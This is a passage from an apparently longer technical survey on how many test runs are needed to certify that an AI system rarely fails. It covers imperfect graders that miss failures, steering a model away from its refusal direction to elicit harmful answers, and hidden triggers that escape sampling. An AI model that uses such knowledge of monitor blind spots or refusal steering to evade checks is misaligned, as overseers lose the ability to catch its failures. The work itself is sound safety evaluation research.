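For 2,995 clean runs the result is 0.022, about 22 times the exact bound, and getting down to 0.001 would take 1.5 million clean runs. The inequality is loose here because it does not account for how little counts of rare events vary. But unlike Clopper–Pearson, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, it also covers graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a user's files that the agent damaged.

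### The price of confidence and the price of a lower bound

The number of clean runs needed is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. Confidence is therefore cheap and a small ε is expensive:

| Bound ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | δ of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 2,062 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 20,713 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 207,223 |

Reducing the error allowance from one in twenty to one in a billion, a factor of 50 million, multiplies the number of tests by about seven. Reducing ε by the same factor multiplies the number of tests by about 50 million, which makes very low failure rates impractical to certify by plain testing.

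Drawing large samples of language-model output already takes considerable computing time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, which took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. The paper notes that its 99 per cent confidence level applies to each prompt separately. If the 50 results are independent, the chance that all the bounds are true could be as low as 60 per cent. Dividing δ by 50 would restore 99 per cent confidence in the whole set and, for a zero-failure bound, would require less than twice as many runs.

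### Independence, a fixed system and the right distribution

The formula treats every run as a fresh piece of evidence. Testers often write a few scenarios and generate many variants of each, and an agent that handles one variant safely will probably handle its siblings safely too. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a standard correction for the same problem in animals sampled by herd. If the tester takes b animals from each herd and ρ measures how alike herd-mates are (from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical), the sample carries as much information as an independent one that is smaller by a factor of

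1 + (b − 1)ρ

Suppose that 3,000 test runs consist of 30 variants of each of 100 scenarios, and that ρ is 0.2. The factor is 6.8, so the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 440 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 0.007 instead of 0.001. If the variants of each scenario always succeeded or failed together, the runs would provide only as much information as 100 independent tests. The correction is only approximate for rare failures.

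The system must also stay the same throughout, and the tester must not choose it by its results. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of the agent, each with a failure probability just above 0.001, and releases one that completes 2,995 runs without a failure. Each version has almost a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent.

The remedy is again to divide δ by the number of candidates. For twenty versions, this doubles the runs per version to 5,989. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this correction to choose among candidate instructions for a guardrail, a model that screens incoming requests and blocks malicious ones. Each candidate has to meet a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of attacks it lets through, calculated with this smaller error allowance.

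The bound holds for the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. If no input is more than five times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure probability in deployment is at most five times the bound. But if 2 per cent of real requests are of a kind the tests never include, the agent could fail on all of them, and no number of test runs would reveal it. The Lumos figure for private emails, by contrast, may far exceed the rate in ordinary use, because it comes from prompts designed to cause the failure.

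### A grader that makes mistakes

Suppose that the grader catches only a share s of the failures. A run then fails and gets flagged with probability s·p, so n runs without a flag show that s·p is at most about 3/n. The bound on p itself is therefore about

3/(n·s)

A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound, and one that misses 90 per cent multiplies it by ten.

Veterinary officials use this calculation to show that a country is free of an infection. They cannot test every animal with a perfect test, so they choose a low "design prevalence" and sample enough animals or herds that they would probably find the infection if it were at least that common (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

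*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* calculates how many herds must be tested for a viral disease of cattle. For a design prevalence of 3.5 per cent of herds, a blood test that detects 80 per cent of infections and 95 per cent confidence, the result is 106 herds. The formula (1 − 0.8 × 0.035)^n ≤ 0.05 gives the same number, while a test that detected every infection would require 85. The 80 per cent figure is uncertain. An early field study in Bulgaria found 59 per cent, which would raise the requirement to 144 herds, although later trials found 75 to 80 per cent.

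For an AI system, the tester can estimate s by giving the grader runs that are known to be failures. If the grader catches all 299 such runs, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 per cent. The error allowances for the two claims add up, so a bound on p that relies on both has a confidence of only 90 per cent unless the tester uses a smaller δ for each. The known failures also have to be typical of those the system will produce. A grader trained to spot crude deletions may catch all of them and still overlook an agent that empties files without deleting them.

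Graders also raise false alarms, which can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to allow for both kinds of error when the judge is a language model. If the judge flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the harmless runs, it will flag a share f + (s − f)·α of all runs from a system with failure probability α. The tester therefore checks whether the observed share is below this threshold. The tester estimates s and f by comparing the judge with human labels on a small sample, then lowers the threshold to allow for error in the estimates.

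This works well when failures are common. In one of their simulations, Feng and colleagues tested for a failure rate of 25 per cent with 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. With a good judge, the test was noticeably more powerful than one using only the human labels. At low failure rates the advantage disappears. For example, if s is 0.9 and f is 0.05, the judge flags 5 per cent of runs from a perfect system and 5.85 per cent of runs from a system that fails 1 per cent of the time.

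To tell these apart, the tester has to know f very precisely. Under the formula from Feng and colleagues, even with unlimited labels from the judge, a perfect system would need about 1,750 human-labelled harmless runs to have a 50 per cent chance of passing. The tester could certify the same 1 per cent without a judge, using 299 clean human-graded runs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations lose precision for rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

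A simpler solution is to have people examine every flagged run. Meletis and colleagues explain that veterinary officials take the same approach when a disease is absent or rare, following up each positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, people would examine about 150 of 2,995 runs, and the tester would then only have to account for missed failures.

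Letting the judge abstain does not stop it from missing failures. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web for evidence when it is unsure and passes the case to a human if it remains unsure. The method guarantees, with high confidence, that at most a chosen share of the verdicts the judge does give are wrong. But if 1 per cent of an agent's runs are failures, a judge that approves every run misses every failure and is still wrong only 1 per cent of the time. A safety bound depends on the share of failures the judge catches, and a low overall error rate does not guarantee that this share is high.

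### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that testing has a limit separate from undecidability. Agarwal considers a verifier that examines a system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". The verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal claims that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

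Part of the proof restates the hardness results for neural networks and Turing-complete systems. The part about testing starts from the fact that a tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them although only one is aligned. The verifier has to give both systems the same verdict, so it is unsound if it certifies them and incomplete if it rejects them.

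Agarwal illustrates this with a toy example. The inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and each system has a threshold θ. The system gives the right output for inputs above θ and the wrong one for the rest, so its failure probability on uniformly random inputs is θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot tell them apart.

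In this example, however, one input is enough. A verifier that tries 0.05 gets the right output from every system with a threshold below 0.05 and the wrong output from every system with a threshold above it. It misjudges only one aligned system, the one whose threshold θ is exactly 0.05.

To get a general bound, Agarwal lets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems move. Any n inputs divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. An opponent who knows the inputs puts the boundary in the middle of that interval. To stay sound, the verifier must then reject all the aligned systems in the lower half of that interval, a share of at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

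This reverses the usual order, since people normally set a safety standard before testing against it. The bound also depends on the verifier choosing all its inputs in advance. If it instead halved the remaining range after each answer, ten inputs would leave a gap of about 1/1000, far below the minimum of 1/22 given by Agarwal's formula.

### The threshold example under random testing

Random inputs weaken the opponent further, because nobody can arrange for two systems to agree on inputs the tester has not yet drawn. Each uniformly random input has a 2 per cent chance of landing in the gap between 0.04 and 0.06. The chance that 149 of them all miss it is 0.98^149, or just under 5 per cent. So 149 random inputs are enough to distinguish Agarwal's two systems with 95 per cent confidence, even if the tester does not know where the gap is. This is the same as the zero-failure calculation, with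 "lands in the gap" in place of "fails".

That figure relies on knowing that the systems have thresholds, which no one knows about a language model. Without this knowledge, the tester can estimate the failure rate and certify the system if the estimate is below 5 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 runs keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5 per cent, whether the system fails 4 per cent or 6 per cent of the time. An exact binomial calculation reduces the number of runs to about 1,300.

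Results from property testing, the study of algorithms that examine only a small part of a large object, help explain why randomness is useful. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, considers how to tell whether most of the bits in a long string are ones. A deterministic algorithm has to read at least half the string even to distinguish a majority of ones from all zeros, because if it has read fewer bits and found only zeros, the rest could all be ones. An algorithm that reads bits at random can distinguish a majority of ones from any string that is clearly less than half ones, and the number of bits it needs does not grow with the length of the string.

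Goldreich also proves that even a randomised algorithm must read a fixed fraction of the bits to give the right answer for every string, including those just one bit short of a majority. Statistical testing likewise gives no reliable verdict on borderline systems. Distinguishing failure rates of 4.99 and 5.01 per cent takes far more runs than distinguishing 4 from 6 per cent, but the smaller difference rarely matters in practice.

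Agarwal acknowledges that a finite number of tests can provide statistical assurance if soundness is replaced with a small permitted probability of certifying a misaligned system. The trilemma therefore rules out a certificate that is never wrong, which random testing does not offer. Gumbau Mezquita extends the trilemma to finite systems by appealing to how computationally hard they are to verify, but that version also concerns exact verdicts.

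The argument about finite sets of inputs also applies only to verifiers that treat the system as a black box. A verifier that could read θ in the toy system's code would not need to try any inputs. Agarwal's own experiment used the internals of a small neural network to compute guaranteed limits on its output for a whole region of inputs at once. It certified infinitely many inputs, but these made up only 49 per cent of the region in which the network was supposed to be safe.

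Agarwal's objection is stronger when the two systems differ very rarely. Suppose one system never fails and another fails on one input in a billion. A tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the difference, and an opponent can always make the difference smaller. The difference is irrelevant if the safety standard is a failure rate below 0.001, since both systems meet it. But no number of clean runs can show that a system meets a standard of never failing.

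Agarwal also points out that testers cannot measure alignment directly, so they grade a proxy, such as a reward model's score or a human reviewer's opinion. Estimating s does not remove this problem, because testers estimate it against human labels, and the labellers may share a blind spot or disagree about what counts as harm. Feng and colleagues caution that any bias in the human labels carries over into their certificates. More runs reduce uncertainty about how often the system fails by the grader's standard, but not about how far that standard is from the safety property people care about.

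## Failures too rare to appear in tests

A system that fails once in a million runs will probably complete ten thousand tests without failing, but it will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times every day.

### The arithmetic of scale

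After ten thousand clean runs, the zero-failure bound allows a failure probability p of up to 0.0003, or 300 failures in the next million runs. The true number could also be zero. To calculate how likely a clean million is, a tester needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about p before the tests. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean runs it turns into the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the chance that the next N runs are all clean is

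∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+N) dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

After n = 10,000 runs without a failure, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives about a 1 per cent chance that the next N = 1,000,000 runs will also have none. If N is n + 1, about as many runs as were tested, the chance is exactly one half. The uniform prior is pessimistic, because it gives the first run a 50 per cent chance of failing. A tester with good reason to expect a reliable system would calculate a higher chance, but the increase would come from that reason and not from the tests.

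A calculation without a prior also requires far more test runs than the system will have uses. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any failure in N uses. The probability of failure per use, p, can then be at most about 0.05/N, and certifying this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 58N test runs without a failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, because civil aviation commonly aims for no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on ten thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at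 this level.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to avoid the testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, but they too need excessive amounts of testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one can still work when another fails. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and do so independently, they will fail together in only one hour out of ten billion. But an experiment to confirm that independence would have to measure how often both fail together, and such failures are too rare to measure by testing.

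Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, more often because it is hard to demonstrate than because it is hard to achieve. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at the strictest safety level, even though another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

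Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

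Software developers have an advantage over car makers in testing because they can run thousands of copies of a system at once. This makes it practical to test a million short conversations, but it helps less with agents whose tasks take hours or whose results need a human grader.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety assessors usually know something about a system already, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without inventing a full prior. They state one or two beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the answer under the least favourable one. In a 2020 paper listed in City Research Online, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues studied how to assess self-driving cars from operational testing.

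Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that p is at most 10⁻⁷, and needs to be 95 per cent sure that it is at most 10⁻⁶. The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at 10⁻⁷ and the other 10 per cent just above 10⁻⁶, where clean runs are most likely to hide a violation. After n clean runs, the odds that the system meets the standard are

9 × e^(n(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)) to 1

The assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 830,000 runs without a failure, compared with three million for the zero-failure bound. Unlike that bound, the Bayesian result is a probability about this particular system, and it is only as good as the prior belief used to calculate it.

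The saving depends on a prior belief that the system meets a stricter standard than the one under test. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure only that p is at most 10⁻⁶, the standard under test, gains nothing, because the least favourable prior splits its weight between 10⁻⁶ and a value just above it, and no number of failure-free runs can distinguish the two.

Another version allows for the possibility that the software has no faults. If an assessor gives this a probability of 90 per cent before testing, then after 10,000 clean runs the chance that the next million are clean is at least 90.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the uniform prior. Nearly all of that 90.5 per cent comes from the assessor's initial belief.

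For a small railway controller, an assessor could base a belief that the system is faultless on mathematical proofs, a simple design and the developer's record with similar products. Nobody has comparable evidence for a large language model. Angell and colleagues drew harmful answers from all five of the safety-trained models they sampled, which is direct evidence that such models have faults.

### Importance sampling

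Instead of waiting for a rare failure, a tester can make it common and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often than the target. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the target was to produce it:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p_target(x)/q(x)

The sum runs over k sampled outputs, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The target and the proposal give x the probabilities p_target(x) and q(x). If a harmful answer has a one in a million chance under the target and a one in ten chance under the proposal, each sample of it counts as 0.00001 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target can.

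Angell and colleagues used this to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given question. They took 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark and asked them without any attempt to bypass the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely next word at every step, it answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models tested, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

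To build each proposal, they altered the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. They found a direction in these numbers associated with refusing requests and steered the model away from refusal. They used a tenth of the questions to choose how strongly to steer, how much to blend the steered model with the original, and after how many words to switch back. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

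The comparison with brute force used 10,000 answers per question, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, where the method would be most useful. A more serious problem arises when the proposal rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the target gives dangerous instructions openly with probability 0.0001 and hides them in a poem with probability 0.001. Steering makes the open kind common but reduces the probability of a poem to one in a million. A thousand samples will then almost always contain no poem, and the estimate will be near 0.0001, about a tenth of the true rate. About once in a thousand attempts, the samples will include a poem with a weight of 1,000, which raises the estimate to about 1. These rare high estimates make the method correct on average, but someone who runs the test once will almost always get an estimate that is far too low.

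Blending the original model into the proposal guarantees that the proposal can produce every output the original model can, but it may still make long outputs far less likely. If the original model has a weight of one half in choosing each word, the proposal is only guaranteed to give a 100-word answer at least 1/2^100 of its original probability.

Importance sampling can give a true upper bound if someone can prove a limit on the weights. For example, if the proposal makes every harmful answer at least a thousand times likelier, no weight exceeds 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality then shows with 95 per cent confidence that, after 1,000 samples, p is at most about 0.00004 above the estimate. Steering has no such proof, so its results are only estimates.

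### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A precise estimate of the probability of harm from one query may be of little use in predicting it for another. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. A deployed model receives millions of different queries, and much of the risk may come from a few of them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how likely the worst queries are to produce an unwanted behaviour. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows that behaviour. Even when every sampled answer is harmless, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 is more worrying than one with 0.000001.

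One method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries with higher scores, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries.

This means that −ln p, where p is the worst query's elicitation probability, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, so the forecast for the worst in ten thousand is 10^−2.67, or about one in 460, and for the worst in a hundred thousand it is 10^−1.78, or about one in 60.

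Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, such as an ingredient, instead of judging whole answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

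The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates, which matter most for safety, made up 34 per cent of the forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

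These are useful warnings, but they depend on a smooth tail, in which the ten riskiest test queries resemble the even riskier ones that come later. If one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model comply every time, a set of 1,000 test queries has a 98 per cent chance of not including the phrase, and the ten highest scores will then show no sign of it. Among 90,000 queries, the chance of meeting it at least once is about 83 per cent. A deliberately hidden trigger would cause this kind of isolated failure, but a quirk of the training data could too.

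Under fairly general conditions, by the central theorem of extreme value theory, the distribution of a sample's maximum approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. The theorem does not establish whether a thousand queries are enough to reveal the shape. Jones and colleagues chose one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They acknowledged that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

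### Estimates from inside the model

Sampling uses only a network's inputs and outputs, although its developers can read every weight. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has explored whether one could estimate a failure probability from the network's internals without finding an input that causes the failure.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to try estimating the probability of a rare output without finding inputs that produce it. A program that scrambles its input with the cryptographic function SHA-256 produces any particular output extremely rarely, and nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to it. Importance sampling therefore fails, but treating the outputs as random gives the probability immediately.

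They compared methods on three tiny transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a particular token (a word or fragment of one) would be the model's top choice after random text from one of eight distributions. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

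Their method based on internals, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the final activations for those random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The resulting estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For instance, if the two parts are never both extreme on the same input, combining them creates failures that the model would never produce.

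Importance sampling performed best in this comparison, but only after Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have for a real model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling then often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The decomposition method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

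Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be the last of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the step before. The algorithm starts with a population of artificial activations and keeps those closest to producing the token. It then makes slightly altered copies of the survivors, raises the threshold for survival and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each round.

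On average, this method was more accurate than the decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of the worst underestimates arose because the artificial activations came from a fitted distribution whose tails did not match those of the model's real activations. The decomposition does better when underestimates are penalised heavily, as they should be for catastrophic failures, because it tends to overestimate. This tendency was observed in only three small models and does not guarantee an upper bound.

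ARC's later work uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm describes the input distribution using cumulants, numbers that capture the average, then the spread and correlation, and then progressively finer departures from a bell curve. It then calculates, layer by layer, how the weights change this description.

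For networks with a fixed number of layers and n units per layer, they proved that this can reach a given small average error about n times faster than sampling. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer.

The networks, however, were untrained and had random weights. The proof bounds the error averaged over random draws of the weights, so the error may be larger for a particular network, and training deliberately produces weights that a random draw would be unlikely to give. The theorem also concerns the network's average output. An error of 0.001 may be harmless there, but it would make an estimate of a one-in-a-million failure probability useless, so only the experiments support using the method for rare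 events. The approach could one day expose an isolated failure that no sample contains, but only if the cumulants preserve the features that cause it.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that AI safety becomes impossible to verify just as it becomes essential. The argument depends on the need to certify ever smaller failure rates. A more capable system can do more damage, so society accepts a smaller chance of disaster. Yao presents as a theorem that the tolerable error therefore falls towards zero as capability rises without limit.

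The argument uses a rule from risk analysis that society tolerates an accident killing N people only if its frequency F satisfies F · N^α ≤ k, where k is a constant and α is at least 1. If possible damage grows without limit, the acceptable frequency must approach zero. But this nearly repeats the paper's assumption that the required error approaches zero for highly capable systems. The theorem as stated assumes only that tolerance keeps decreasing, which doesn't mean it approaches zero. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 + 1/C keeps decreasing as capability C grows but never drops below 0.001. The number of people an accident can kill is also limited. With α = 1, k = 0.001 a year and eight billion people, the acceptable frequency is about 10⁻¹³ a year, which is above zero but far too low for any test to confirm.

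Even without the theorem, wider use alone lowers the error rate that can be tolerated per decision. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion will fail about every 11.6 days.

The paper then claims that checking for such small error rates is computationally intractable, and that a requirement of 10⁻⁹ falls "squarely" within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The proof turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a system with m-bit inputs that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. A single bad input among the 2^m gives a failure rate of 2^−m, so the proof applies only to tolerances below 2^−m. A system can meet such a tolerance only by never failing, so the theorem is about perfect safety even though it is stated for a positive error rate.

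For inputs of 30 bits or more, 2^−m is smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the theorem does not cover the paper's own example. It covers that tolerance only for inputs of at most 29 bits, where a tester could try all 537 million possible inputs. As inputs get longer, the range of tolerances the proof covers shrinks, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. Random testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ takes many tests because the tolerance is small, not because the inputs are long.

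In another theorem, Yao states that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen weights would have no chance of giving a safe one. The proof relies on the claim that there is an unsafe network arbitrarily close to any safe one. This contradicts the paper's observation that the safety margin changes continuously with the weights. A network with some margin to spare stays safe under every sufficiently small change, so it sits inside a region of safe networks that has positive volume. Yao also presents a simulation of 50,000 random linear policies as support for the theorem. In that simulation, 186 policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01 and so counted as safe, whereas a set of measure zero would almost certainly have yielded none.

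## Conformal prediction and the coverage it guarantees

In conformal prediction, the developer picks an acceptable error rate and then adjusts how readily the system gives a definite answer until it meets that rate, whereas testing measures how often a finished system fails. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s. It works with any model, including one that nobody can analyse, but it guarantees the error rate only on average, and only for data that resemble the data used to set it up.

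### Split conformal prediction

Suppose that a model screens requests to a chatbot and gives each one a probability of being harmless, dubious or dangerous. Nobody knows whether these probabilities are accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, turns such numbers into a guarantee:

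1. Collect n requests that the model did not see in training and have people label them. These are the calibration examples.
2. Score each example as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
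4. For each new request, list every label whose score would be at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the list contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. The chatbot answers if "harmless" is the only label on the list, refuses if "dangerous" is the only one, and otherwise abstains and passes the request to a person. Coverage is the guarantee that the list contains the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time.

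The proof needs only that the n calibration examples and the new request are exchangeable, so that every ordering of their n + 1 scores is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new request's score is then equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, which has probability

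k/(n + 1)

For k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, this is at least 1 − α. The correct label is on the list exactly when its score is at most q, so the list contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so neither undecidability nor the size of the network matters. The guarantee would hold even if the model's probabilities were random noise, but then the lists would be long and people would have to examine most requests. The filter that Melo and colleagues proposed was only as reliable as its judge, whereas with conformal prediction a poor judge leads to more abstention instead of more errors, provided that people labelled the calibration examples correctly.

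### Why a miss rate of 0.001 needs 999 examples

A finite threshold has to be one of the n calibration scores, so ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ cannot exceed n. This requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), so α = 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration examples. With 998, the threshold would have to be the 999th smallest score, which does not exist. The threshold is then set to infinity and every list contains every label, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

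The zero-failure bound needed 2,995 clean runs for the same rate. Conformal prediction appears to need only a third as many because its guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 999 examples, the threshold is the largest score. Its true miss rate exceeds ε only if none of the examples came from the highest-scoring fraction ε of cases, which has probability (1 − ε)^999 if the examples are independent. For ε = 0.001 this is 37 per cent, so more than a third of developers who followed this procedure would deploy a threshold that misses more often than one time in a thousand. Reducing that share to 5 per cent takes 2,995 examples, because the formula is the same as for the zero-failure bound.

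The variation matters less at looser targets. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 examples and a 90 per cent target, the coverage of any one threshold typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent.

### Bounding a loss instead of a miss rate

Some errors are worse than others, and a yes-or-no miss rate ignores the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution and L_i(λ) the loss on example i. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

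(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, as long as the most cautious setting keeps every loss within α. The formula uses the worst possible loss for the new case because the actual loss is unknown. Using the actual loss would give a setting that is no more cautious. By exchangeability, the expected loss at that setting would be at most α, and extra caution cannot increase the loss.

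Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the software fails to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.1, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987. The standard deviation was 0.0114, so many splits must have exceeded the target. An average loss of 0.1 could also mean that the software misses one polyp in ten completely.

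Some natural measures of harm do not fall steadily as a system becomes more cautious. If a chatbot withholds more answers, the share of harmful ones among those it still gives may rise, because the extra answers it withholds may be mostly harmless. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that for such losses their method can fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. One fix is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this works well only if the original loss nearly always falls as caution increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee requires stability rather than a steadily falling loss. Stability means roughly that one more calibration example would hardly change the loss at the chosen setting.

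*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the condition by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test. The developer presumes that a setting's expected loss exceeds α and certifies the setting only if that would make the calibration data very unlikely. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer can judge this with Hoeffding's inequality, as in random testing. The developer again has to divide δ by the number of candidates, here the settings tried. With confidence 1 − δ, every certified setting has an expected loss of at most α.

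The added confidence requires a stricter limit on observed loss. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, conformal risk control accepts a setting whose observed loss is up to 0.0991. Learn then test, at 95 per cent confidence, requires at most 0.061 for a single setting and 0.038 if the developer tries a hundred. A developer who tests the settings in an order fixed in advance, from most to least cautious, and stops at the first that fails does not need to divide δ among them. A false certificate would require the first unacceptable setting in that order to pass its test, which has probability at most δ.

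### Language models and their tools

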